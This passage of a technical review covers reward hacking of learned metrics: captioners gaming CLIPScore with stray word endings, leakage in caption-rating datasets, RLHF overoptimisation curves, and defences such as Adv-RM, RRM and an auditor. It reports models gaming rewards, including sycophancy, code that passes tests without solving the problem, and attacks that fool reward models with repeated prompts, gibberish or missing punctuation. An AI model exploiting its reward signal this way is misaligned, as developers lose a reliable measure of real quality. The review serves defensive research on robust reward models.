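CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860, while CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. A caption for a photo of an airport ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The captions for a photo of elephants and a photo of a man cycling past a train both ended with "motion stance ear stance". CLIPScore evidently rewarded these endings, or at least did not penalise them enough to stop the captioner adding them. The first part of each caption still described the picture, so the failure was milder than the one under BLEURT, where a hotel review replaced the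 whole translation.

CLIP was also better at finding an image from its garbled caption than from a caption written by a person, ranking the right image first 42.5% of the time compared with 29.5%. This isn't independent evidence of quality, because a CLIP model did both the searching and the scoring.

### Synthetic bad grammar

To repair the reward, Cho and colleagues damaged human captions with a script that chose one of five operations at random.

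| Operation | What the script did |
|---|---|
| Repeat | Copied a run of one to three words into one to three random places |
| Remove | Deleted a run of one to three words |
| Insert | Added one to three random words |
| Swap | Replaced one to three words with random ones |
| Shuffle | Put all the words in random order |

They added a small network, the grammar head, that reads CLIP's vector for a caption and estimates the probability $g(c)$ that the caption is grammatical. Intact captions had the label $y=1$ and damaged ones $y=0$, and training minimised the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction,

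$$-y\log g(c)-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-g(c)\bigr),$$

together with CLIP's original loss. This changed the grammar head and CLIP's text network but not its image network. The new reward was

$$R=2\cdot\text{CLIPScore}+g(c).$$

Some of the labels must be wrong. Deleting "black" from "a black dog" leaves a grammatical phrase, but the script labels it ungrammatical. Such errors are less serious here than with MetricX's missing full stops, because many of the script's other changes do make the sentence ungrammatical.

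The grammar head doesn't use the image, which may be why it could succeed. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP treats a caption as an unordered set of concepts when comparing it with an image, but not when representing the text alone. The paper studies which attribute belongs to which object, not grammar, but it suggests that CLIP's text vector contains structural information that the comparison with the image doesn't use.

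### Training against the repaired reward

The table compares captioners trained on different rewards. The fourth column shows how often CLIP ranked the right image first. The last column gives CIDEr on a separate set of 1,000 images, for which annotators had written detailed captions.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image first | CIDEr, detailed captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human captions only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% | 13.5 |
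| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% | 12.8 |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% | 13.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0 |
| CLIPScore and grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% | 19.3 |

With the grammar score added to its reward, the captioner kept about two-thirds of the improvement in finding the right image, and its captions matched the detailed human ones best. Its caption for the airport image became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which mentions the wet conditions and has no stray words at the end. Adding CIDEr to the reward also prevented the collapse, but the resulting captions were hardly more distinctive than those from a captioner trained on CIDEr alone.

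This test is stronger than checking the grammar head on new damaged captions, because the captioner had 25 passes to find text that scored too high under the repaired reward. The ungrammatical word strings did not reappear in any of the published examples. But Cho and colleagues did not count grammatical errors or repeated words, and CIDEr is a poor substitute for those counts. In a later evaluation (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024, *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*), a modern language model's long captions scored 0.0 on CIDEr, and human captions scored lower than an early neural captioner's. Part of the recovery in CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 could therefore come from captions that were shorter or closer to COCO's style.

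The experiment also changed the text network and the reward formula at the same time. Cho and colleagues did not train a captioner on the new CLIPScore without the grammar score, so we can't tell whether the new similarity score penalises bad grammar more than the old one did. The grammar score may have produced all of the improvement, much like the language check that Liu and colleagues added to MetricX.

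The captions still had other faults. One described "a person walking on a bike", and another described a single zebra as "standing together". Neither fault is mainly grammatical, so the grammar head was unlikely to penalise them.

Ten annotators compared captions from a captioner trained on the repaired reward with those from two others, one trained only on human captions and one trained on CIDEr. They judged 50 images on each of five criteria. Overall, they preferred the repaired-reward captions in 51.0% of cases and the CIDEr captions in 30.8%, a clear difference. Against the captioner trained only on human captions, the figures were 49.0% and 41.8%. With 500 judgements, a gap of this size could easily be chance, although Cho and colleagues describe the preference as strong. On relations between objects, these two captioners were almost level, at 44.6% and 44.2%.

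These results show that the repaired captioner could compete with ordinary ones. They don't measure the effect of the repair, because the annotators never saw captions from a model trained on the unrepaired reward, and grammar wasn't one of the five criteria.

Randomly damaged captions also don't much resemble captions with endings like "motion stance ear stance". *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (2024) used more realistic bad examples, which came from a model trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the metric. In one published comparison, a captioner trained on a fine-tuned CLIPScore corrected a wrongly named object but wrote ungrammatically, while one trained on the improved metric named the object correctly in a grammatical caption.

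### PAC-S and PAC-S++: synthetic good examples

Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, added good examples instead of bad ones. Their metric, PAC-S, fine-tunes CLIP on COCO, whose captions are cleaner than text from the web. For each photo, a captioning model wrote an extra caption, and for each human caption, the image generator Stable Diffusion made an extra picture. With $V$ and $C$ for the real images and captions and $V'$ and $C'$ for the generated ones, the loss is

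$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{V,C}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{L}_{V',C}+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{V,C'},$$

where each term is CLIP's matching loss and the two $\lambda$s set the weight of the synthetic data. Nothing in this loss asks the metric to reject a scrambled caption. Ahmadi's tests included PAC-S and found it largely insensitive to the structure of a caption, like CLIPScore.

The successor, PAC-S++, fine-tunes more of CLIP by adding small trainable matrices to every layer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.545 with the expert ratings, compared with 0.512 for CLIPScore. Fine-tuning on real COCO data alone reached 0.539, so the synthetic data contributed about a fifth of the improvement.

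Sarto and colleagues then trained captioners on both metrics and, unlike Cho and colleagues, counted the errors. The table gives the average number of repeated words and repeated four-word sequences per caption. A caption has a bad ending if it stops at a preposition, a conjunction or a word like "a".

| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words | Repeated four-word sequences | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
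| None | 119.4 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| CIDEr | 143.3 | 1.4 | 0.002 | 32.3% |
| CLIPScore | 1.4 | 11.2 | 1.012 | 34.8% |
| PAC-S++ | 51.8 | 4.2 | 0.129 | 1.3% |
| PAC-S++ with human captions as references | 118.9 | 1.5 | 0.011 | 0.9% |

Training on PAC-S++ almost eliminated bad endings and greatly reduced repetition. Some of the remaining repetition is harmless, since a longer caption uses "a" more often. But length can't explain the repeated four-word sequences, which were still dozens of times as common as before reward training. One caption described "a green loaf of green bread". Adding human references to the metric reduced repetition much further.

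CIDEr, an older metric that only counts words, can also reward bad grammar. Nearly a third of the captions generated after training on it broke off mid-phrase, like "Three people sitting on a bench on a." Many human captions contain "on a", so the extra words probably raise the score by matching them.

Sarto and colleagues acknowledge that captioners trained on PAC-S++ still miscount objects, add plausible background details that aren't in the image, and get positions wrong. In one example, the caption describes a plane as flying between two buildings when it is behind them. These captions are fluent but factually wrong, and training the metric on extra matching pairs does little to help it detect such errors.

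We also can't say how much the synthetic data helped during reward training. Sarto and colleagues tested its effect only on existing captions, by measuring the metric's correlation with human ratings and how often it scored the better of two captions higher. They did not train a captioner on a version of the metric made without the synthetic data, and the cleaner COCO captions may explain most of the improvement. The optimisation was fairly mild, with one pass through the data at a low learning rate, although this was enough to ruin the captions from the model trained on CLIPScore. No human raters judged the results.

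### Test captions in the training data

More recent captioning metrics learn from human ratings directly. Three of them, Polos, DENEB and Pearl, came with their own collections of rated captions, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the collections by image content and found that they share many examples. Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the ratings in Polaris's test set, and Nebula's contains 50.2%. The shared examples almost always have identical scores, so training a metric on Spica or Nebula gives it many of the answers to the Polaris test.

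To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl on Spica with and without the duplicates. Its correlation on the Polaris test set (multiplied by 100) was 61.3 with them and 57.6 without. The duplicates raised the correlation by 6.4 points on captions that were also in the training data, but by only 1.2 on images that were not. In a control experiment, they removed the same amount of similar data but kept the duplicates, and the advantage on the repeated captions remained. That advantage also grew with every pass through the training data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4 after the fifth. We would expect this if Pearl was memorising ratings.

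DENEB gained less than one point from duplicates. Nebula stores each rated caption once, with its average score, whereas Spica stores every rating separately, so each duplicated caption appeared about six times per pass in Pearl's training. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with more capacity to memorise gained more, so the overlap alone isn't enough to work out how far a published score is inflated. Zhang and colleagues do not dispute the main results in the papers that introduced these metrics, because each paper tested its new metric on data with almost no duplicates.

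### What remains of the metrics' advantage

Zhang and colleagues then reranked 33 metrics without the duplicates. The table shows some of the results on the Polaris test set. The last column leaves out captions with the lowest possible human score, most of which don't belong to the image.

| Metric | All captions | Without the lowest-rated |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, a general model used as a judge | 60.5 | 33.4 |
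| Ridge regression | 59.5 | 31.4 |
| Polos | 58.9 | 30.5 |
| DENEB | 58.3 | 29.8 |
| Pearl | 57.6 | 27.8 |
| Pearl, trained with the duplicates | 61.3 | 34.1 |

Pearl would have come first if the duplicates had stayed in its training data, but it came twelfth without them. On an older set of expert ratings, however, it came third. Ridge regression, a simple linear formula applied to the outputs of existing image and text models, did at least as well as the three specialised metrics on all three recent test sets. Part of its advantage came from a newer image–text model. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the same CLIP features as Polos, the two performed about equally well. Much of these metrics' performance therefore seems to come from the models they are built on.

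The difference between the two columns matters for optimisation. Zhang and colleagues show that the correlation over all captions is a weighted sum,

$$\tau=w_1\,(2A-1)+w_2\,\tau_{\text{rest}},$$

where $A$ is the probability that the metric scores a random lowest-rated caption below a random better one, and $\tau_{\text{rest}}$ is the correlation among the better ones. For the best metric on Polaris, this gives $0.45\times0.934+0.55\times0.334\approx0.60$. About 70% of its correlation comes from recognising captions that are plainly wrong, which nearly all recent metrics do well.

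A decent captioner rarely produces such captions, so a metric used to choose or reward its outputs mostly has to rank acceptable ones. CLIPScore is weak at this. When all captions in the three recent test sets were included, it beat a version of BLEU that counts single words, but it lost to that version once the lowest-rated captions were left out. Fluent captions with one wrong fact are also a problem. For a picture of a woman and a man, the specialised metrics gave a high score to a caption that mentioned two women.

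In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 33 metrics but didn't use any of them to train a captioner or choose its outputs.

### How duplicates can flatter a repair

Duplicates alone raised Pearl's score on Polaris by 3.7 points, without any synthetic captions. Suppose a developer adds synthetic bad captions to Spica's training set, trains Pearl on the result and finds that it scores several points higher on Polaris than a version trained on other data. The duplicates could explain that gain, so it wouldn't show that the repair works on captions unlike those it was designed for, even though Polaris is a separate collection. To isolate the effect of the repair, the developer would have to remove the duplicates and train Pearl both with and without the synthetic captions.

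Synthetic data can introduce leakage of its own. If a script damages a training caption and the test set contains another damaged version of the same caption, the metric may recognise the original instead of the type of error. To guard against such overlap, Sarto and colleagues left out images from the metric's training data when they tested PAC-S++ on COCO captions with one wrong object. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that shared images alone inflate scores, but their data could not rule out an effect of a few points.

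Leakage can also affect a test that repeats the optimisation. Sarto and colleagues trained PAC-S++ and the captioner on the same COCO images, so during reward training the metric scored captions for pictures whose correct captions it had already been trained on. The metric may be harder to exploit on those pictures than on new ones. The researchers also tested the finished captioner on other collections, where training on PAC-S++ again gave much higher CIDEr scores than training on CLIPScore (49.1 compared with 2.1 on one of them). These results show how the captioner performs on new images, but measuring how well the metric resists exploitation there would require running the reward training on images that weren't used to train the metric.

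## Reward models for language models: overoptimisation and adversarial training

The reward models that companies use to train chatbots are also learned metrics, and optimising against them can fail in the same way as it does for translations and captions. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried a more ambitious repair than damaging text with a script. They trained a language model to find bad responses that a reward model overrated, added about 1,000 of these to the reward model's training data, and repeated the search. After two rounds the search stopped finding such responses, and a chatbot trained on the repaired reward model kept its gains for two to three times as many training steps. But the chatbot's best quality rose only slightly, and the method can miss errors that reward models share.

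### Learning from pairs of responses

A translation metric usually learns to predict ratings on a fixed scale, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt $x$ and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference into a probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$:

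$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the other one.

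This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. This makes synthetic examples easier to label. A developer only has to pair a bad response with a better one, rather than guess whether it deserves a 5 or a 25, as MetricX's developers did. But the loss also does little to control how much worse the bad response scores. Once it trails by five points, the loss for that pair is below 0.01, and further training on the pair barely widens the gap.

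Gehrmann argues that reward models and metrics are nearly the same thing, but notes that a metric usually judges one defined aspect of quality, whereas a reward model has to score responses to almost any request and judge whether the chatbot should have refused. The right answer can depend on a company's policies, so reward models are hard to compare between organisations.

This breadth can reduce accuracy. Gehrmann ran a 2022 version of CometKiwi, with 550 million parameters, on difficult translation pairs from a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did better on translations from Chinese into English, at 77% to 59%.

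Researchers had used metrics as rewards in text generation for years before chatbots and already knew that this could produce disfluent text. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, did not cite any of this work or evaluate its reward model.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained is called the policy. Training it on the reward alone would let it drift into strange text, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model $\pi_0$:

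$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely give. The reward model was trained on people's ratings of responses similar to the starting model's, so it should be most reliable when the policy stays close to that model.

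Best-of-n sampling also shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3.

### The first measured curves

Measuring how quality changes with this distance would require human ratings at many levels of optimisation, which is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

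The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method and proxy. Here $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the rate at which overoptimisation eats into it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula for best-of-n from data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

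The curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy chose "A sponge" from ten candidates, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

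Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's failure on unfamiliar responses. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline if the proxy's errors are normally distributed, because the gold score would then never fall.

### Where each curve peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is $a-2bd$, which is zero at $d=a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, which is zero when $\log d=a/b-1$. Putting these distances into the formulas gives the best gold score each method can reach.

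| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the distance.)

Small changes in $b$ have large practical effects. Suppose best-of-n with some proxy peaks at 1,000 candidates, so that $d$ is about 2.4. Doubling $b$ would move the peak to about 11 candidates, while halving it would move the peak to around 50 billion, far more than anyone would generate. A repair that halves the rate of overoptimisation could therefore make best-of-n safe in practice, even though the curve would still turn down eventually.

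The distances in the table don't show which method is safer, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

They also varied the KL penalty. With a larger penalty, training settled closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance from that model was not measurably higher, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a developer can use the penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward model but not to get higher quality from it.

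Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

### More data and larger reward models

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. $b$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning $a$ hardly changed, and since the peak depends on $e^{a/b}$, a modest fall in $b$ moves the peak much further out. If a fall in $b$ raises $a/b$ from 2 to 3, the peak is 2.7 times as far away and 1.8 times as high.

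More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Three more passes through the same data reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

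Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

They prove bounds of this form for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. They did not use human preferences or train a policy.

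Such growth is very slow. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. But the proof assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about how good they are. Adversarial training deliberately breaks this assumption by looking for comparisons that the reward model gets wrong.

In all these simulations, the gold score may differ from real quality. In the OpenAI experiments, the gold model and the proxies were built on the same family of language models, so they probably shared some errors, which the gold score can't reveal. People could also disagree with the gold model. Real quality may therefore peak earlier than the gold score does.

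### Repeated rounds in theory

Instead of optimising against one reward model for a long time, a developer can stop after a while, collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out what their formula implies for this. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, the total gain is

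$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

Compared with a single round, the policy gains an extra $b\,d\log k$. The peak moves to $k$ times the distance and becomes $k$ times as high. This can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and the researchers expected the formula to break down when each round covers too short a distance. They did not test the formula, which also assumes that people, or a gold model, label new responses in every round. Bukharin and colleagues wanted the benefit of repeated rounds without the repeated labelling.

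### Adv-RM: training a model to find bad responses

Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with scores adjusted to the same scale. $R_1$ is the target. A third model, the attacker, starts as an ordinary chatbot (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that $R_1$ scores high and $R_2$ scores low. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

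$T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that a response scoring below this threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight $\lambda$ is well above 1 because, with equal weights, the attacker could earn a high reward from responses that both reward models score highly, as long as $R_1$ scores them higher. In a simulated test, equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

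Bukharin and colleagues then keep only responses that score above the threshold and on which the two models disagree by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than on the starting model's responses. They do not have people check that these responses are bad, relying instead on a simulation with a gold model. In that simulation, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's responses. Disagreement is therefore usually a sign of low quality only when it is extreme.

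An attack succeeds if the reward model scores the attacker's response above another response but the judge prefers the other one. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and gave human annotators 50 pairs per method.

| Reward model attacked | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
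| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By comparison, the human annotators judged only 18% to 24% of attempts successful when the attacker was a policy trained for too long on the reward. These policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The 24% in the table is much lower than the human figure for the same model, perhaps because the attacks also fooled the Llama judge.

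Each reward model had its own fault. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, a weakness similar to that of judges that accept empty answers. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long response, and the 340-billion-parameter one scored text without punctuation too highly. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. A developer who scripted examples of known faults would probably have missed some of these.

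### Retraining and searching again

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with a response from the starting model that $R_1$ scores above average, and label the adversarial one as rejected. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded.

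They then trained chatbots on a repaired reward model, this time an 8-billion-parameter model of their own. These chatbots stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many training steps as chatbots trained on the unrepaired reward model. The repaired reward model therefore held up better under renewed optimisation by a policy whose goal differed from the attacker's.

The effect on quality was much smaller. In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues found only a small improvement in the best gold score the policy reached, though the score then declined more slowly. They say the main benefit was robustness against reward hacking. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

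A developer who knew exactly when to stop training could therefore have got nearly the same chatbot from the unrepaired reward model. In practice, developers don't have a gold score to show when to stop, so a longer stretch of safe training is useful. But two rounds tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting chatbot worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the reward model overfitted to the examples because they were too similar to each other. COMET's sensitivity to wrong numbers also declined when the share of synthetic data went above 10%, although the faults and training methods were very different.

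### Errors that both models share

The labels in Adv-RM depend on disagreement, so an error that both reward models make goes unnoticed. The weight $\lambda$ makes this worse. Suppose, as in the earlier model of translation metrics, that each reward model's score is the sum of the response's quality $Q$, an error $C_{\text{both}}$ common to both models and an error $E_k$ of its own. Above the threshold, the attacker's reward is then

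$$R_1-\lambda R_2=-(\lambda-1)(Q+C_{\text{both}})+E_1-\lambda E_2.$$

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=10$, a response that both models overrate by one point lowers the attacker's objective by nine points, so the search steers away from errors that the two models share.

In the simulation, the two reward models learned from the same comparisons labelled by the gold model, and differed only in the random order of the data. If two models learned this way from the comparisons of people who preferred long or flattering answers, both would probably pick up that preference. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that every reward model overrates.

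Two recent theoretical papers make the same point about ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part, and shows that disagreement between judges gives information only about the individual part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against an average of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. If the models share a bias, the result instead converges to the policy that the biased average favours.

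Using models from different companies may not prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems with a reward averaged over four models from different families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, while the average reward continued to rise.

### One failed search is not proof

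The attacks stopped working after two rounds, but this shows only that one kind of attacker could no longer find responses on which these two models disagreed strongly. An attacker with a different starting model, more training or another choice of $R_2$ might have found more. As in the toy example of a blind spot, making flawed outputs rarer can delay the collapse without preventing it. A gain of two to three times as many steps is such a delay.

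The choice of judges adds some doubt about the results. The gold model in the simulation was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which the attacker fooled with gibberish in 83% of cases. It was also one of three judges of the chatbots trained on real preferences, alongside DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B. If a chatbot had learned to exploit a weakness of that model, that model's scores would not have revealed it. People judged the attacks but not the finished chatbots, so only models' judgments support the claim that those chatbots are better.

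Independent work supports the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training for reward models, then used the resulting models to train two Llama chatbots. These chatbots tended to stay closer to the starting model than ones trained on an ordinary reward model, and a language model judge preferred them. The judge's preference makes it less likely that they stayed close only because they learned less. Stronger adversarial training had no significant advantage over a medium amount, which suggests a limit to what adversarial examples can add.

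### RRM: responses to the wrong prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler augmentation that needs no attacker. It starts from the observation that a reward model can do well without using the prompt. If people chose the longer response in 80% of training pairs, a model that only counted words would be right 80% of the time. A model could rely on bold text, bullet points or an opening like "Sure, here is the response:" in the same way.

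To break these associations, they supplement each prompt's two responses with the chosen and rejected responses from two other, randomly selected prompts. Each of the prompt's own responses is labelled better than each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight new pairs. Any two borrowed responses are labelled a tie, which gives six more. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question now loses to an answer to the right one, so length and formatting become less useful as cues.

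MetricX's training data included unrelated translations to teach the metric that they are bad. Here, the responses borrowed from other prompts also change what the reward model learns about relevant responses. The labels assume that even a rejected response is better than an answer to a different question, which will nearly always be true.

Most of the new pairs were too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of them with an existing reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

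Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that superficial cues matter less in mathematics and code, and that other kinds of reward may suit those subjects better.

They also used both reward models to choose among responses from the chatbot Gemma-2-9b-it. The table shows how often the chosen responses beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, with and without a correction for length.

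| Reward model and number of candidates | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM, 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Original, 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM, 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

RRM's advantage grew with the number of candidates, as we would expect if the original reward model were being exploited. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on whether scores are corrected for length. With 64 candidates, RRM leads by 22 points with the correction and by 5 without it. No human raters compared the responses, and an automatic judge may favour long answers, so the uncorrected figure could understate the improvement.

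In another test, Liu and colleagues added an artificial cue, the opening "Sure, here is the response:", to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data, and then to some of the candidates. The ordinary reward model picked candidates with this opening more often than RRM did. This shows that the method can weaken a cue its designers didn't specify, unlike a length penalty or a rule about punctuation, which targets a cue chosen in advance.

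Training on responses borrowed from other prompts should be less useful against faults that depend on the prompt, such as sycophancy. A sycophantic response agrees with something the user has just said. A borrowed response neither agrees nor disagrees with this user, so including it in training pairs should do little to reduce the reward model's preference for agreement.

Bukharin and colleagues compared the two methods and called RRM a strong baseline, though chatbot training was more stable with Adv-RM. RRM adds more than a million training pairs, created without reinforcement learning. Adv-RM adds at most a few thousand, but each takes much more computation to find. RRM weakens general cues and Adv-RM looks for particular faults, so developers could use both, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest.

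### Adversarial Reward Auditing: a detector inside the training loop

A developer can leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model to recognise responses that exploit it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this by training two models against each other. The Hacker writes responses that score highly on the reward model. The Auditor, a small network, uses the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker receives a higher reward if it also fools the Auditor, so both improve over many rounds.

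The Auditor then takes part in the chatbot's training, where it scales down the reward for each suspicious response:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a response that the Auditor gives an 89% probability of being genuine keeps 79% of its reward, while one given 21% keeps about 4%. The 89% and 21% were the Auditor's average estimates for 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, respectively, which the reward model could hardly tell apart. The formula needs positive scores, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If a suspicious response scored −2, multiplying by 0.04 would raise its reward to −0.08.

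Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, where a model makes tests pass without solving the problem. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses to separate the value of the adversarial data from that of the Auditor.

| Reward used for training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
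|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

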